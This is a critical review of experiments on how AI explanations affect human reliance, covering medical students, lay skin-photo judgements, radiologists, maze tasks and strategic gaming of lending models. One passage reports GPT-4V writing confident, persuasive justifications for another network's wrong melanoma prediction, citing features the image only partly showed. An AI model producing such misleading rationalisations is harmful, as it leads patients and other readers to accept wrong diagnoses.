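Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, recruited 257 fourth- to sixth-year medical students in Wuhan, China. Each student worked through 15 cases from a bank of exam questions. For each case, they divided 100 percentage points among five possible answers, then saw a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o and could change the division. About half of the students also saw the reasons for the recommendation, such as the symptoms that pointed to a particular diagnosis. Students earned more by putting more weight on the right answer, and their accuracy also increased a donation to patients with ALS.

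The AI was right in 73 per cent of the 3,855 decisions. In the results, "accuracy" means the average probability that students assigned to the right answer after seeing the advice.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation alone | 87.4% | 14.3% |
| Recommendation with explanation | 93.7% | 9.4% |
| Effect of the explanation | +6.3 points | −4.9 points |

Because the AI was usually right, explanations raised accuracy by 3.3 points overall.

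An undated draft of the same study, *AI Transparency Paradox*, gives a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6 in its abstract. It is probably the earlier draft, since one table number is still blank. Its figures are also inconsistent. The main table shows the same 6.3 and 4.9 as the December 2025 version, but the text below it gives 6.0 and 4.4, so the December figures are the better ones to use. The undated draft also predicted that explanations would do more harm than good per case, which didn't happen, while the December version predicts only that they help when the AI is right and harm when it is wrong.

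The average loss was 4.9 points, but students who had started with the right diagnosis lost much more. Before seeing wrong advice, they gave the right answer a probability of about 80 per cent. Afterwards they gave it 36 per cent if the advice came without an explanation and 21 per cent if it came with one. The wrong recommendation therefore lowered the probability about three times as much as adding an explanation did. Deceptive verdicts likewise did most of the harm in the headline experiment. Students who had started with a wrong diagnosis already gave the right answer a low probability, so wrong advice could not lower it much further. When the AI was right, these students gave the right answer a probability of 75 per cent without an explanation and 88 per cent with one.

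To measure over-reliance, Khanna and colleagues worked out how accurate a student would have to believe the AI was for her change of mind to make sense. Suppose she gives diagnosis B a 30 per cent chance, and the AI then recommends B. An AI that is right 73 per cent of the time will recommend B with probability 0.73 if B is correct. If one of the other four diagnoses is correct, it will recommend B with probability 0.27/4, or 0.0675. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, says that she should now give B a chance of

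(0.3 × 0.73) / (0.3 × 0.73 + 0.7 × 0.0675) ≈ 82 per cent.

If she goes to 92 per cent instead, she is treating the AI as if it were correct about 87 per cent of the time.

With explanations, students treated the AI as 88.2 per cent accurate on the cases it got right and 79.2 per cent accurate on those it got wrong. The first figure is 15.2 points above the AI's real accuracy, a gap emphasised in the abstract. But students who saw no explanation still treated the AI as 83.9 per cent accurate on the cases it got right, so the explanations account for only 4.3 of the 15.2 points, and the rest came from the recommendation alone.

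Deferring may have been reasonable for these students, because the AI was better at diagnosis than they were. They got 61.7 per cent of questions right in a warm-up test, and a student who put all her weight on the AI's answer every time would have scored 73 per cent. The groups that received explanations averaged 70.4 and 72.1 per cent, and those without averaged about 68. No group did better than copying the AI, and explanations seem to have helped mostly by bringing students closer to doing that.

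The experiment also tested whether stating uncertainty protects people from wrong advice. Some students saw a single recommended diagnosis, and others saw probabilities, such as 70 per cent for B and 30 per cent for A. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered the first group's performance by 3.1 points and the second group's by 6.6. Khanna and colleagues conclude that explanations turn expressed uncertainty into persuasive guidance, so combining the two backfires. This conclusion is too strong, because each loss has a standard error of more than 2 points and the difference between them could easily be chance. After wrong advice, students who saw probabilities with an explanation also still put more weight on the right answer (11.6 per cent) than students who saw a single diagnosis with an explanation (7.3 per cent).

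### Lay people and skin photographs

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested 623 people with no medical background. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis*. Each participant saw 12 photographs of skin and decided whether each showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous cancer. They judged every photograph both with and without help from an AI, which was right about ten of them and wrong about two.

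All of them saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. Some also saw a heat map of the regions that mattered most, some saw similar images with the same diagnosis, and some read an explanation written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images. The table shows how much each kind of help changed accuracy, in percentage points, compared with no help.

| Type of help | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
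|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The kinds of help that raised accuracy more when the AI was right also lowered it more when the AI was wrong. Explanations would produce this pattern if they simply made people agree with the AI more often. The differences in the last column could be due to chance. The evidence that written explanations did extra harm when the AI was wrong is somewhat stronger (*p* = 0.035).

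A separate network made the predictions and GPT-4V then justified them, so GPT-4V's text could not be a record of the network's reasoning. In one case the network mistook an unusual but benign mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V described signs of melanoma, writing that one half of the mole did not match the other. Xu and colleagues report that GPT-4V rarely invented a feature. More often it cited a real diagnostic criterion that the photograph met only partly or unclearly, which someone without training can't easily notice.

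Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right, written explanations had the clearest advantage over heat maps and similar images among the explanations rated as poor, so the text could be persuasive without being good. The researchers acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone, and more tentative text might have done less harm.

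### How accurate the AI has to be

Both studies found that explanations raised average accuracy and made people do worse when the AI was wrong. Whether the average rises depends on how often each kind of case comes up. Let *q* be the share of cases the AI gets right, *g* the gain from the explanation in those cases, and *h* the harm in the others. The explanation raises average accuracy if *q·g* is greater than (1 − *q*)·*h*, which means that

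*q* > *h*/(*g* + *h*).

For the lay people, the written explanation should be compared with the prediction alone. By that comparison, the explanation added 4.8 points (13.4 − 8.6) when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 points (21.1 − 14.6) when it was wrong.

| | Gain (*g*) | Harm (*h*) | Break-even accuracy | Accuracy of the AI used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 6.3 | 4.9 | 44% | 73% |
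| Lay people | 4.8 | 6.5 | 58% | 83% |

Both AI systems were well above the break-even point. In 1,000 judgements by lay people, the AI would be right about 833 times, and written explanations would lead to about 40 more correct decisions in those cases. They would also lead to about 11 more errors in the other 167. Overall accuracy would rise by about 3 percentage points, but people whose moles were among the 167 would, on average, have been better off without the explanations.

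This pattern holds for AI assistance in general. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the study's authors, told Zewe that an error by the model hurt lay people more than a correct answer helped them. Lay people benefited overall only because the researchers had trained a very good model.

The break-even figures are rough. If we treat the gain among medical students as exact and vary only the harm across its 95 per cent confidence interval, the break-even point ranges from 23 to 56 per cent. For lay people, the reported interval for the extra harm gives a wider range, from about 6 to 66 per cent.

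The calculation also assumes that *g* and *h* stay the same as the AI's accuracy changes. They probably wouldn't, because people who keep catching an AI's mistakes may start to ignore it, which would shrink both the gain and the harm. But a patient who photographs one mole has no chance to notice repeated mistakes, and may not learn for months whether the answer was right.

A model's accuracy can also be above the break-even point on average but below it for some patients. Suppose a skin model is right 90 per cent of the time on light skin and 50 per cent on dark skin. With the lay people's figures, written explanations would raise accuracy by about 3.7 points for light-skinned patients and lower it by about 0.9 points for dark-skinned patients. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by training their melanoma model to be about equally accurate on both. They also cite an earlier study in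 which a highly accurate AI system narrowed the gap in primary care physicians' accuracy between light and dark skin, while one that was right 47 per cent of the time widened it.

Finally, the formula gives an extra error the same weight as an extra correct decision. If an extra error counts three times as much, the break-even points rise to 70 per cent for the students and 80 per cent for the lay people, just below the accuracy of the AI systems they used. If it counts four times as much, they rise to 76 and 84 per cent, and explanations do more harm than good in both studies.

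For skin cancer, it is realistic to treat some errors as worse than others, because a false alarm causes worry and a needless appointment, while a missed melanoma can be fatal. Half of the photographs showed melanoma, but AI help mostly improved accuracy on the harmless moles, which rose by about 11 points. Overall accuracy rose by about 6 points, which implies a gain of only about 1 point on melanoma.

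### Are experts better protected?

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task. The physicians saw a photograph of a skin condition and typed their three most likely diagnoses, with hundreds of diseases to choose from. Without AI help, their first choice was right only 11.5 per cent of the time. The AI's prediction alone raised this by about 26 percentage points, and the prediction with a written explanation raised it by about 18.

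MIT's news office therefore reported that clinicians did best with the prediction alone, which is what the best estimate suggests. But the 8-point difference could well be due to chance (*p* = 0.27), and the data are also compatible with written explanations being about 4 points better. A safer conclusion is that explanations did not clearly help the physicians.

Wrong predictions did not lower the physicians' accuracy, with or without an explanation. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Orson Xu, the lead author, attributes the contrast with lay people to experts' ability to check an explanation against what they already know, whereas people with less experience may treat it as part of the evidence. This fits the Wuhan results, where, when the AI was right, explanations helped most for students who had no correct diagnosis of their own.

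However, physicians who get about one case in nine right by themselves have very little accuracy to lose. Suppose a physician thinks a rash is eczema, the AI says psoriasis, and it is really Lyme disease. If she switches to psoriasis, she has accepted a wrong output, but her accuracy hasn't changed because her first answer was also wrong. The lay people started at about 70 per cent on a question with two answers, so each time they accepted a wrong prediction, they missed a point they would have got by rejecting it. The physicians may well be more resistant than the lay people, but a measure based on lost accuracy will exaggerate the difference.

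In a fairer comparison, 320 medical students did the same task as the physicians. The researchers called people "deferential" if they were right only on cases where the AI was also right. After statistical adjustment, the deferential share was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (*p* = 0.04), and people who knew less about skin disease were also more likely to be deferential. This supports the claim that expertise protects people. However, someone who ignores the AI completely but can't diagnose the two or three cases it gets wrong will also be labelled deferential, so the measure partly reflects lack of knowledge rather than deference. The same flaw affects the finding that deferential people did worse without AI, since people who know less are less likely to get the cases the AI gets wrong right on their own.

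Written explanations did have one clear benefit for physicians, whose confidence matched their accuracy much better. The correlation was 0.49, compared with 0.08 when they had no AI help, and the benefit persisted when the AI was wrong. A physician who knows which of her diagnoses may be wrong can order a test or ask a specialist. Among lay people, written explanations made confidence a worse guide to accuracy on the cases the AI got wrong.

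The physicians' resistance was also weaker when they saw the AI's answer and a written explanation before making their own judgement.

Misleading explanations may harm beginners while correct ones fail to help them. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, ran a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations significantly reduced the students' accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. If the true gain were zero, explanations from an imperfect AI would not be worth giving to these students. But a trial of this size could easily miss a gain of a few points, and the more advanced students in Wuhan did gain.

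Studies of dermatologists have been more favourable. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, the AI marked regions of the image and described what it had found there. This made dermatologists more confident in their diagnoses and more trusting of the system than an ordinary AI system did, though the added trust is useful only if it goes to correct outputs. A later eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), also reports more accurate diagnoses. These explanations use criteria that specialists already apply, so a specialist can look at the marked region and judge whether the feature is there.

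### Radiologists and the form of the explanation

The strongest evidence that explanations can help experts comes from an experiment comparing different forms of explanation. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases each, with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image per case. One group had no help. A second group received a diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation. A third received GPT-4's five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, a format doctors often use themselves. A fourth received GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning towards a single diagnosis.

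| | One diagnosis, little or no explanation | Five ranked diagnoses | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy (first answer) | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no help | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Wrong diagnoses followed, when the explanation was also wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Only the step-by-step group did significantly better than radiologists without help. It beat the group that received little or no explanation by 7.2 points (*p* = 0.04). As defenders of explanation would hope, the radiologists who read the reasoning accepted more good advice than those given little or no explanation, without following wrong diagnoses more often.

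But GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step. It diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly in that form and 15 in the first, and the extra case could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points. Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this advantage in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step group still did better (*p* = 0.016). When they kept only the cases on which all three forms were right or all three were wrong, they found no significant benefit. The second test is stricter but discards the cases on which the forms differed most, so neither test settles whether GPT-4's higher accuracy explains the group's better results.

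The benefit also fell from 12.2 to 4.6 points when the researchers adjusted for text length and the time radiologists took. That adjustment may remove part of the real effect, since an explanation might work by getting people to spend longer on a case.

The ranked list did badly, although doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. The lists were only slightly longer than the step-by-step texts, so length wasn't the problem. Perhaps seeing five justified options makes readers think someone has already considered the alternatives, or perhaps the cases on which the list's first answer was wrong were unusually hard. GPT-4's first answer was wrong on seven cases in the list format, compared with five and four in the others, so each rate in the table's last row comes from a handful of cases. Those rates are a reason to test ranked lists again before using them, but they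 are weak evidence about how often radiologists would follow wrong advice in a hospital.

### When the explanation is right and the answer is wrong

An explanation can be more or less accurate than the answer it supports. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) examined this with chest X-rays, using written explanations, visual ones and both together. Explanations improved people's performance when their accuracy matched the answer's. A mostly wrong explanation of a right answer lowered performance, presumably because people noticed the errors and rejected the answer too. A correct explanation of a wrong answer also did harm, because it misled people into agreeing. For instance, a text might correctly describe a shadow on the lung but attribute it to the wrong disease, and a reader who confirms that the shadow is there may stop checking.

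The radiologists showed no sign of this second effect. With the ranked list, they followed 63 per cent of wrong diagnoses when the explanation was correct and 80 per cent when it was incorrect. With little or no explanation, the figures were 25 and 31 per cent. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that whether the explanation was correct mattered much less than whether the diagnosis was. Their experiment included too few wrong diagnoses to rule out the danger that *Fool Me Once?* found. But the conflict between the studies means that checking whether explanations are factually correct is not enough to show that they are safe.

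### Tasks with a checkable answer

Experiments outside medicine suggest that the effect of explanations depends on the task as well as the person. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2024), Lane, Boussioux and colleagues ran a field experiment in which 228 people made 3,002 decisions while screening entries to a global health competition. GPT-4 recommended whether an entry should pass each criterion, and some screeners also saw its reasons. Seeing the reasons made no significant difference to how often screeners followed recommendations on objective criteria, but they followed recommendations on subjective criteria, such as the quality of an idea, 12 percentage points more often.

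Screeners can check an objective criterion against the entry itself, but they have no similar way to check a judgement about quality, so a well-written argument influences them more. The effect was similar for experts and other screeners, which suggests that expertise protects people mainly when it gives them something to check an answer against. The study can't show over-reliance directly, because nobody knows the right answer to a subjective question. Some screeners who changed their minds may have been persuaded by a good point.

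In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues showed 308 people a language model's answers to factual questions and varied whether the answers came with explanations or sources. Explanations again increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. But people relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

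Readers willing to spend the time can use sources to check an answer without relying on the model's own argument. A contradiction in the explanation also warns them, even if they know nothing about the subject, but contradictions appear only when the model writes badly. When GPT-4V described a benign mole as melanoma, its explanation was coherent, so a lay reader had no contradiction to notice.

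## Why do people overestimate what an explanation tells them?

Many people aren't cautious about explanations they can't check. Researchers have proposed several causes. People may overrate their own understanding until somebody tests it, take a long and fluent answer as a sign of competence, decide that checking isn't worth the effort, or prefer not to know what an explanation would reveal. Effort has the best experimental support because researchers have varied it directly and seen over-reliance change. The evidence that people overrate their understanding is strong for everyday devices but weaker for AI models, and much of the case for fluency is still inference.

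### Overrating one's own understanding

Most people think they know how a bicycle works until someone asks them to explain it. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood various devices and natural phenomena, explain some of them, and then rate their understanding again. The new ratings were lower, a pattern Rozenblit and Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth.

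A hard question might make anyone less confident, so the fall in confidence alone doesn't prove much. But Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one’s understanding*, report that adults judge their knowledge of facts, procedures and stories much more accurately. The illusion seems particular to explanations, perhaps because an explanation has no clear finishing point. Someone either can or can't name the capital of Peru, but it's hard to say how much they must know to understand a crossbow. People also mistake knowing the names of the parts for knowing how they work together.

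A feature attribution could easily encourage that mistake. A loan officer who reads the attribution in the earlier loan example can say how much high utilisation and short history each counted. But she might wrongly expect the model to penalise an applicant with high utilisation and a long history.

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the illusion extends to attributions of this kind. Participants without technical training played private lenders on a fictional lending platform. They saw a spreadsheet of 16 loan requests with a model's prediction of each one's default risk, shaded to show how much each entry had contributed. The model combined the votes of 100 decision trees but used only seven features. The researchers observed 40 people in person, then ran the study online with 107 more. Participants rated their own understanding lower after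 the researchers examined it, as Rozenblit and Keil's work would predict.

This is indirect evidence of false understanding. Some people who had understood the model may have rated their understanding lower after a difficult exam. A comparison with other kinds of knowledge ruled out this objection for crossbows, but this study's hypotheses did not include one. Xuan and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They tested whether people noticed when an explanation couldn't answer a question, and people usually didn't.

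### Taking length and fluency for competence

A placebic explanation has the form of a reason but no content, such as "we recommend this meal because our system selected it". The idea comes from a 1978 experiment in which people were more willing to let a stranger go first at a photocopier if he said he had to make copies, which was obvious. The empty reason worked for a small request but not for a large one. In 2019, Eiband and colleagues tested placebic explanations in an app that recommended food, and people reported trusting it about as much as when the explanations were real. The study was a small laboratory one, and people who say they trust an app may not accept its mistakes.

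Longer explanations also seem to make people more confident. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reports that in a 2025 study of 301 people by Steyvers and colleagues, more elaborate explanations from a language model increased confidence in its answers without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. If, for example, confidence rises from 60 to 75 per cent for both right and wrong answers, readers feel better informed but are no better at choosing which answers to accept.

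Koch goes further and suggests that people may take a fluent explanation as evidence that they have understood. This is plausible, but the experiment he cites measured confidence in the model's answers, and people can trust an answer without thinking they understand it. He also cites work by von Zahn and colleagues in which explanations improved people's judgement of what they knew. Those explanations made it easy to see where the model's reasoning differed from the reader's own.

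Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an explanation from that of the answer it supports. In their first experiment, 27 master's students solved visual puzzles that required them to infer a missing panel from a pattern. They first answered alone, then could revise their answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing either a written explanation or a heat map.

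| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Students became more accurate when they saw the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only when they then saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further. The rise in confidence is unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.01), but it is only a fifth of a point. Some of it may come from having more time to settle on an answer, because the explanation always came last and no group got a third look at the puzzle without one. With only 27 students, the experiment could also have missed a small gain in accuracy. The explanations combined text with heat maps, so the results are weak evidence about fluency in particular.

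### The cost of checking

Accepting advice without checking it can be a sensible choice. Suppose an AI system is right with probability *q*, a right answer is worth *b*, and checking costs *c* in effort and always reveals the right answer. Checking changes the result only when the AI is wrong, so it is worth doing if

(1 − *q*)·*b* > *c*.

If the AI is right 80 per cent of the time and a right answer is worth 50 cents, checking its answer is worth at most 10 cents of effort. An explanation will therefore reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking easy enough to be worthwhile.

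Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) make this argument in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* and test it in five experiments with 731 online workers. The workers had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested an exit that was usually right about 80 per cent of the time. Some workers also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted route passed through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could see the mistake. Others got the route as written directions ("left, up, right"), which they had to trace for themselves.

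The table gives the main differences in over-reliance. A positive figure means that workers accepted more wrong suggestions in the condition named first.

| Comparison | Maze | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation vs highlighted route | Easy | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| No explanation vs highlighted route | Medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| No explanation vs highlighted route | Hard | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
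| Written directions vs highlighted route | Medium | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Written directions vs highlighted route | Hard | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| Bonus of 1 cent vs 50 cents per maze | Hard | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

These figures are coefficients from statistical models, not percentages. They are probably differences in log-odds, because the interval for another comparison in the paper reaches 154, and two percentages cannot differ by more than 100. On that reading, if workers accepted half of the wrong suggestions on hard mazes without an explanation, they would accept about 15 per cent with a highlighted route. A later experiment with different workers found a larger difference (2.47).

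The results fit the theory well. Highlighting helped on hard mazes, where it saved the most work, and a larger bonus made workers more careful. In an exploratory test, the route turned blue after passing through a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw this version. In the last experiment, workers were willing to give up about 19 more credits out of 100 for highlighted routes than for written directions.

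The claim that explanations make no difference on easy tasks is less secure. Vasconcelos and colleagues count it as confirmed, but the interval for easy mazes is wide enough to include a large effect in either direction. The theory had also done badly in two earlier studies, which asked questions about Wikipedia passages. The researchers stopped both early because the effect didn't seem large. They suggest that the task was too easy, since participants could skim even the longer passages for the answer. They may be right, but the theory's main support then comes from a task they chose because it suited the theory.

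The maze experiments also count against the idea that people trust any explanation just because it is there. Workers who got the tedious written directions accepted about as many wrong suggestions as those who got no explanation. But a list of directions may not sound as authoritative as a fluent paragraph about a diagnosis, so this doesn't rule out that fluency increases trust.

A highlighted route is also an unusual explanation because anyone who checks it finds out whether the answer is right. A loan officer can read an attribution in seconds and still not know whether the applicant will repay. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that Shapley attributions don't necessarily show whether a prediction is true. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos says that developers have few techniques whose results take much less work to check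 than the task itself. If so, the effort of checking also helps explain why explanations so often failed to protect people in the medical experiments. For a lay person reading about a mole, learning enough to check the text would take far more effort than the answer seemed worth.

Cohen and colleagues' second task gives the theory some support outside mazes. They gave 80 students verbal reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admissions test, along with answers from an AI that was right on six questions out of ten. Students who saw only the AI's answers got 48.5 per cent right, and those who also read explanations by a language model got 72.5 per cent. The explanations made students more likely to accept the AI's right answers and to correct its wrong ones (47.5 per cent of the time, up from 27.5).

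A separate experiment with 100 students found no significant benefit from explanations on the visual puzzles. The effort of checking could account for the contrast. A reader can compare a written argument directly with a written question, but has to translate a written account of a visual puzzle back into shapes, much as the workers had to trace written directions through a maze. Cohen and colleagues offer a similar account, but it remains a guess because the two tasks also used different AI models. The LSAT statistics also call for some caution, because the paper reports exactly the same test result for accuracy and for error correction, which looks like a copying mistake.

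### Choosing not to look

People sometimes decline a free explanation, even one they could read in a moment. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* describes an experiment by the economist Alex Chan in which participants decided which of two unemployed borrowers should get a real, interest-free loan of $10,000. An AI had rated one borrower low risk and the other high risk. About 80 per cent of participants chose to see the ratings, but only about 45 per cent chose to see an explanation of them when they could.

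Some participants earned more if the loan was repaid, which gave them a reason to follow the ratings and avoid learning that they might depend on race or gender. These participants were more eager than others to see the ratings but more likely to avoid the explanation, by about 10 percentage points when the experiment drew attention to fairness. This gap almost disappeared when Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones, which is good evidence that these participants were avoiding what the explanation might reveal about discrimination.

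But this motive doesn't explain most of the refusals, because more than half of participants declined the explanation and the gap was only 10 points. Many may have thought that an explanation wouldn't change their decision.

Chan's other experiment suggests that people are bad at judging how valuable an explanation is. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether a two-year gap in employment had caused an AI to label a loan high risk. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent those two years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because participants now had a reason to disregard the label if the gap had caused it, but not if something else had. Yet their offers fell by 25.6 per cent. Offers rose only when the experiment took participants through this reasoning, in which case they increased by 23.7 per cent.

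These participants underestimated an explanation rather than reading too much into it. Someone who never opens an explanation can't misread it, but avoiding it can still protect a false belief, such as a loan officer's belief that the ratings she follows have nothing to do with race.

### Learning the wrong reasons

People may also keep a mistaken explanation after the AI stops advising them. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 160 people, who sorted photographs of buildings into three architectural styles: Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian. Participants classified six buildings alone, then 12 with or without help, and then six more alone. The AI's advice was always correct, but one group received incorrect explanations, which described features of a different style. At the end, participants explained each style in their own words, and a language model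 scored their answers.

| Help with the 12 buildings | Accuracy on those 12 | Accuracy afterwards, alone | Score for explaining the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Advice alone | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Advice with correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Advice with incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

The data are weaker than the abstract's claim that incorrect explanations impaired people's ability to do the task. People given incorrect explanations did 11.2 points better at the end than at the start, and their final accuracy was not significantly lower than any other group's. Their own explanations of the styles were significantly worse than those of people who had received advice alone (*p* = 0.046), but not significantly worse than those of people who had received correct explanations or no help.

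Participants probably improved because they had seen a dozen correctly labeled buildings, and could learn what each style looked like whatever the text said. They could also read the correct descriptions of the styles throughout the main task. A person could therefore learn to label buildings correctly while believing the wrong reasons. Accuracy alone wouldn't reveal this danger, because the person would fail only on a building where the reasons mattered. The lower scores for explaining the styles hint that participants held such false beliefs, but don't establish it.

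Spitzer and colleagues describe the effect as lasting, but they didn't test participants again after the study, which took about 15 minutes on average. The false beliefs were about architectural styles, not how the AI worked, and the researchers didn't ask participants how well they thought they understood the styles. The study therefore shows how people might acquire wrong reasons, but not that they were overconfident about them.

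Koch describes a separate experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence an AI expressed. Those who had worked with a confident AI remained more confident after the AI was gone. Feedback on their answers reduced this effect but did not eliminate it.

### When experts misread their own tools

Technical training doesn't reliably prevent these mistakes. In 2020, Kaur and colleagues watched data scientists and machine learning engineers use interpretability tools, which produce charts and attributions to help people find faults in a model. According to Chromik and colleagues, the experts took the charts at face value and failed to use them effectively to find problems in the data or the model. Kaur and colleagues concluded that the tools had encouraged quick, intuitive judgements instead of careful analysis. Chromik and colleagues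 also mention a study by Collaris and colleagues in which users didn't question whether an explanation was valid, even when the researchers prompted them to.

These experts could have tested what they saw by changing an input and running the model again, so lack of skill is unlikely to be the whole reason. The effort of checking may be part of it, because a busy engineer has little reason to spend an hour testing a chart that looks right. But Kaur and colleagues observed people at work without varying how much effort checking took, so this is an inference from the maze experiments.

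## Which remedies reduce gaming and false confidence, and do they conflict?

Whether the remedies conflict depends largely on whether they change the model or what people learn about it. A lender can make its model harder to game without telling applicants any less about it. If it tells them less to reduce gaming, they will understand less and find it harder to spot mistakes.

### Features that are hard to fake

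The lender can score features that are hard to fake, such as the balance an applicant owes instead of her credit utilisation. Strategy-robust training also shifts a rule toward such features.

Discarding a feature that people can game hurts those it would have helped. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) describes a lender that scores applicants on income, a credential and reported assets. Reported assets are informative when people are honest, but anyone can overstate them, so a lender that can't check them may have to ignore them. A retired applicant with a small pension and large savings then loses the best evidence in her favour.

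Using only features that cause repayment can also reduce accuracy. Frequent changes of address might predict default without causing it, and dropping that feature would make predictions worse even if nobody was gaming it. The lender would also need to know which features are causes, and it can't establish that from its past records.

### Checking what people report

A lender that can verify a feature can keep using it without taking applicants' word for it. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, checks raise the expected cost of lying. If the lender detects a lie with probability *p*, and being caught leaves the applicant Δ worse off than getting the loan, the expected cost is the cost of telling the lie plus *p*Δ. She lies only if this is less than both the cost of the least costly honest way to qualify and the value of the loan.

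In their example, the loan is worth 1 and Δ is 2. They calculate the outcomes at detection rates of 5 and 40 per cent, and the middle column uses the same formula.

| Way to qualify | Price at 5% detection | Price at 20% detection | Price at 40% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn the credential | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Raise income honestly | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Inflate income | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Overstate assets | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

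With checking at 5 per cent, the applicant overstates her assets, and at 40 per cent she earns the credential. A level of 20 per cent is already enough to leave her no better off lying than being honest. Checking more than that wouldn't stop any more lies from applicants like her, and it would expose more honest people to false accusations. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that welfare in their model peaks at the lowest level of checking that deters gaming.

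The lender may not choose the fairest way to reach that level. Detecting 4 per cent of lies with a penalty of 10 deters the applicant as much as detecting 20 per cent with a penalty of 2. Checks cost money, so a lender that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will prefer rare checks and harsh penalties. Someone thinking about everyone's welfare would prefer more checks and milder penalties, because a wrongly accused honest applicant then loses much less.

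Verification also shuts out people who are telling the truth but can't prove it. Suppose a lender starts demanding payslips, which stops 30 liars but turns away 50 honest applicants who are paid in cash. The lender makes 20 more mistakes overall, and the new ones all affect people in informal work. Accepting other evidence, such as a record of rent payments, would help some of them but would take longer to check.

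Checking information can also cost more than the information is worth. *Optimal hybrid tax enforcement* (2026) models a tax agency that can use self-reported data to decide whose profits to audit. In its numerical example, the agency does best to ignore the data once verifying them costs more than about 5.7 per cent of the cost of auditing profits.

### Choosing explanations that lead to improvement

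A lender can also choose which counterfactual explanation to give each applicant. *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior* (Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2020) models a lender that gives each refused applicant one target that would guarantee approval. The applicant doesn't know the lender's decision rule or anyone else's target, and she changes her features if approval is worth the effort.

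Among the targets she would be willing to reach, the lender picks the one with the highest probability of repayment. This may take more effort than the easiest target. The lender's aim is to maximise the average of

π(*x′*)·[P(repay | *x′*) − *γ*],

where *x′* is an applicant's features after she responds, π(*x′*) is her chance of approval, and *γ* is the lowest repayment probability that makes a loan worthwhile.

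The lender limits the number of targets because someone posing as many applicants could otherwise reconstruct the whole rule. Finding the best set of targets is NP-hard, so Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez start with no targets, add the one that raises the lender's gain most, and repeat until they reach the limit. Because each target adds less as the set grows, this method always achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible gain.

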